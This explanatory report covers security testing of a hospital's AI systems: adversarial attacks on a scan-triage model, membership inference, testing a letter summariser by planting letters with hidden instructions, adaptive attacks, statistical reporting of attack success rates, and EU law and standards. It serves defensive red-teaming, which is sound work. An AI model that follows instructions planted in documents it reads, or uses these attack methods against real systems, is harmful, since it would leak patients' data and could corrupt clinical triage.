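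The guidance lets testers skip the white-box attack if nobody is likely to steal the model. In its example, a model estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester judges theft very unlikely and starts with a black-box attack, which finds nothing harmful. Still without the real model's weights, the tester then trains a substitute model on a public collection of horse pictures and attacks it with PGD. This produces an image that also causes an unacceptable error in the real model, so the system fails the test.

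At the hospital, skipping the white-box attack would have been a mistake, because a password in a settings file gave access to the registry. A penetration tester can check the claim that theft is unlikely. The hospital also owns the weights and can give them to its testers on the first day, so a white-box test adds little work. It can run both white-box and black-box tests, report both figures, and use the penetration test to decide which one describes the present danger.

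### Passing findings between teams

OWASP advises testers to confirm that an AI agent's safeguards work normally before attacking them. If a filter was switched off all along, a successful attack says nothing about how well the filter resists attack. The hospital can apply this to the whole service, and then arrange the work so that each team's results change what the others do:

1. The penetration testers find out who can reach the weights, the training data, the detailed logs and the API, and give the other teams a list.
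2. The model testers choose their attacks from that list. If the contractor can write to the data store, for example, the privacy tester repeats membership inference on a model trained with a few mislabelled scans.
3. The model testers report what their attacks needed. If fooling the model takes 5,000 queries per scan, the penetration testers check whether someone with several accounts could send that many.
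4. Both groups try to complete one attack from start to finish, such as using a radiologist's account to reach the registry, crafting a scan on the stolen model and submitting it through a clinic's account. They use invented patients and a copy of the service.
5. The engineers fix what they can, and the testers repeat every test that the fix could affect.

The rules for the penetration test have to allow the first and fourth steps, because a tester who must stop after finding a password in a settings file cannot report what it gives access to.

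Tests of the letter summariser need to be divided more carefully, because an attack on it can fail for several reasons. Suppose it answers doctors' questions by searching old letters. OWASP has testers plant a letter through the real intake process, check whether the search finds it, and then check whether the model follows the instructions in it. They also query the search index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a letter the user has no right to see, the test fails, even if the model doesn't use that letter in its answer.

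If the model can also take actions, such as changing an appointment, the testers send forged requests straight to the program that carries them out. A rule that exists only in the model's written instructions will not stop these requests. These checks give a penetration tester a specific flaw to fix, regardless of how the model behaves on a given day.

### Untested threats are findings

If a report lists only successful attacks, readers can't tell whether the testers tried any others. OWASP therefore tells testers of AI agents to set minimum coverage in advance, state how deeply they tested each layer, and report untested threat categories as findings. For systems that retrieve documents, it similarly treats an untested route into the document store as a finding and "not an assumption of safety".

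Applying the rule to the whole hospital service would produce entries such as "Side channels: not tested. Nobody measured whether response times on the shared language-model server reveal other users' letters." A manager then has to order the test, remove the exposure or explicitly accept the risk.

The choice of software can also narrow coverage without anyone noticing. According to OWASP's review of testing tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers evasion, membership inference, inversion, model copying and some poisoning, while Foolbox covers only evasion. A published checklist such as the AI Testing Guide helps reveal such gaps, but it can include only known attacks.

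### Reporting results that vary between runs

The scan model normally gives the same result for the same file, but a language model's output may vary because it is partly random, so a hidden instruction that fails on one attempt could work on the next. OWASP therefore tells testers to repeat the test and report the share of attempts that succeeded instead of a single pass or fail. It also tells them to use the same model version, prompts, tools and settings as the live service.

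Suppose a tester sends the summariser 300 letters with hidden instructions and none of them works. If the attempts are independent, the same reasoning as for failed extraction attempts gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. But the bound is wrong if the attempts are not independent. A tester might write 30 letters and send each one ten times. If each letter either always works or never works, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. The report should give the number of different letters as well as the number of runs.

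The 1% also does not apply to an attacker who adapts by studying each reply and rewriting the next letter, because the 300 letters are a sample of a different kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had stopped almost all fixed prompts, and sending more fixed prompts would not have revealed the weakness.

For adaptive attacks, it is better to count whole campaigns. The tester picks 20 different goals, such as leaking a diagnosis or lowering a patient's priority, and starts a fresh search for each with a fixed number of queries. If all 20 campaigns fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14% per campaign, and it applies only to attackers with similar skill and a similar number of queries. This bound is much higher than 1%, but it is closer to what the hospital wants to know.

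The other tests vary in different ways:

| Test | What can change the result | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Which scans the tester used, and where the attack started | Number of scans, attack, budget, and the worst result for each scan over all starts |
| Membership inference | Which records the tester used, and random choices during training | Numbers of members and non-members, and the range over several retrained models |
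| Prompt injection | The model's random choices, and the wording of the attack | Successes and attempts for each letter, and whether the attacker adapted |
| Penetration test | Usually little, once the tester has found a working attack | Steps to repeat the attack, where the testers looked and for how long |

Sample size matters for all the model tests. A robust accuracy of 91% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the tester attacked 100 scans, and about 2 points if the tester attacked 1,000. This margin accounts only for which scans were chosen, and a stronger attack could reduce the accuracy to well below that range. In a membership test with 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is one false positive, so a single odd record can change the result. Ten thousand non-members would be a more sensible minimum.

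A penetration test that finds no way in does not produce a percentage, because the testers' attempts differ too much and each one depends on what they learned from the last.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose 6 of 300 letters succeeded before a fix and 1 of 300 afterwards. Even if the fix did nothing, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight. The tester should send more letters, including new ones, since the engineers may have built the fix around the six that worked.

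A low rate can still be unacceptable, and OWASP warns against dismissing outcomes with serious effects just because testers seldom saw them. It lets a system pass if an attack sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time. For the hospital, that might be enough for a slow leak of appointment times, but hardly for a brain bleed that nobody looks at for an hour. The testers should also run ordinary scans and letters through the finished system, because a filter that blocks every suspicious letter will block some legitimate ones.

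### Should each kind of test get equal effort?

Many practitioners would spend most of the budget on conventional security. Most known attacks on AI infrastructure began with missing logins, unpatched software or stolen keys, and the attackers wanted money or computing power. These defects are also comparatively cheap to fix, and a single one can invalidate the results of the adversarial and privacy tests.

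Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, support part of this view. They say that testers do not need to compute gradients to break an AI system, and that language models amplify existing security risks as well as adding new ones. In one of their cases, a video-processing AI application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which an attacker could have exploited to make the server send requests to internal addresses. Testing the model alone would have missed this flaw. Their report is good evidence that such flaws occur in AI products, but it is one company's account of its own work, mostly on generative AI, and gives no rates that a hospital could use to divide its budget.

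The main objection is that known incidents are a biased sample. A break-in often leaves a new account, a strange program or a large bill. Membership inference can leave only ordinary queries, and a successful adversarial scan looks like a mistake by the model. If defenders noticed half of all break-ins but only one in 100 membership attacks, 200 of each would produce 100 known break-ins and 2 known membership attacks. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the objection is a reason to distrust the incident count, but it doesn't show that attacks on models are common.

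A second objection is that the harm from an attack depends on how the model is used. Fooling a model that recommends films does little damage, however easy it is. If an attack fools a hospital model that decides which scan a doctor sees first, a patient could die even if no data is lost. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, the harm depends on which operational objective the attack would defeat.

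Both objections are sound, but they justify a minimum amount of time for each test more than an equal split, because the hospital will probably learn more from the first few days of an attack nobody has tried than from a tenth week of network testing. The hospital should start with the penetration test, because its results determine what access the attackers in the other tests have, and should probably give it the largest share of the time. It should then run at least one white-box and one gradient-free evasion attack, a membership test at a low false-positive rate, and an adaptive attempt at prompt injection.

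Other systems need a different balance of tests. A company that installs its model on customers' computers, as Cylance did, has already given attackers the weights, so it should put more effort into evasion tests. A model trained on HIV patients needs a more thorough membership inference test than one trained on everyone who had a scan.

### Who has the skills?

OWASP says that teams testing AI agents need expertise in both machine learning and offensive security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies suggesting that this combination is uncommon among practitioners. In one study, which interviewed people at 28 organisations, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Another, with 72 participants, found low awareness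 of security and privacy threats because developers put functionality first. A third found that people at small companies often did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from other security problems.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The survey is too small to establish that this holds generally, but if it does, the people who build models would be the least likely to ask for a test. The researchers made six comparisons, and only one, a link with education in privacy, would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for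 women in cybersecurity, and attitudes may have changed since.

If the hospital can't find enough people with both skills, it can pair a specialist from each field and make one person responsible for the handover between teams. Automated tools can run many more attacks than people can, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider human judgement crucial, for example in deciding how much harm an unusual output would do in a particular setting.

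### What the law and standards require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

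Article 15 names these threats but prescribes no test, perturbation budget, false-positive rate or pass mark for any of them. Instead, it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to the three-way division of tests because it mentions both attacks on trained models, including membership inference, and attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure.

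The Act's use of "robustness" can mislead a buyer. Article 15 uses the term for resilience to errors and faults, and covers adversarial examples in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, as Nolte and colleagues explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A supplier's "robustness report" might therefore cover blurred scans and faulty scanners but no attacks.

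These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The hospital's model is probably a medical device, which would put it in the second group. But Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the hospital needs legal advice on which date applies.

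A system already in use before its compliance date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may affect a public hospital.

The amendments also let some systems meet the requirements through other laws. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. That act excludes medical devices, so this would probably not help the hospital. The Commission can also limit parts of Article 15 where the safety law covering a product gives equal protection, and must specify where by 2 August 2027.

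ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to test a system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and operators to test it before putting it to use. A hospital that builds and runs its own model is both developer and operator, so both requirements apply. The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent testers, repeating security tests after a major update, and checking that users cannot reconstruct the training data from the system's outputs.

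ETSI names poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as threats an organisation should consider, but does not say which attacks to run or what result is good enough. The hospital could apparently meet every mandatory testing clause without running a membership inference test.

A draft from Europe's main standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), comes closest to a set of required tests. Its chapter on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks, combined red-team exercises, acceptance criteria and the attacker's assumed knowledge. Confidentiality attacks in the draft include membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. But the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Providers may also replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative in writing.

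The draft may still change. Public comment in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. An EU standard becomes especially useful to a provider once the Commission lists it as harmonised, because authorities then presume that a system which follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the AI Act had only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated.

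For now, the hospital has to choose its own pass marks. Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test against measures and thresholds they define beforehand, and the hospital would be wise to do the same now. For instance, it could decide that no altered scan within the budget may move a confirmed brain bleed out of the urgent group in a test of 500 such scans. If it chose a limit after seeing the results, it would be tempted to pick one the model had already met.
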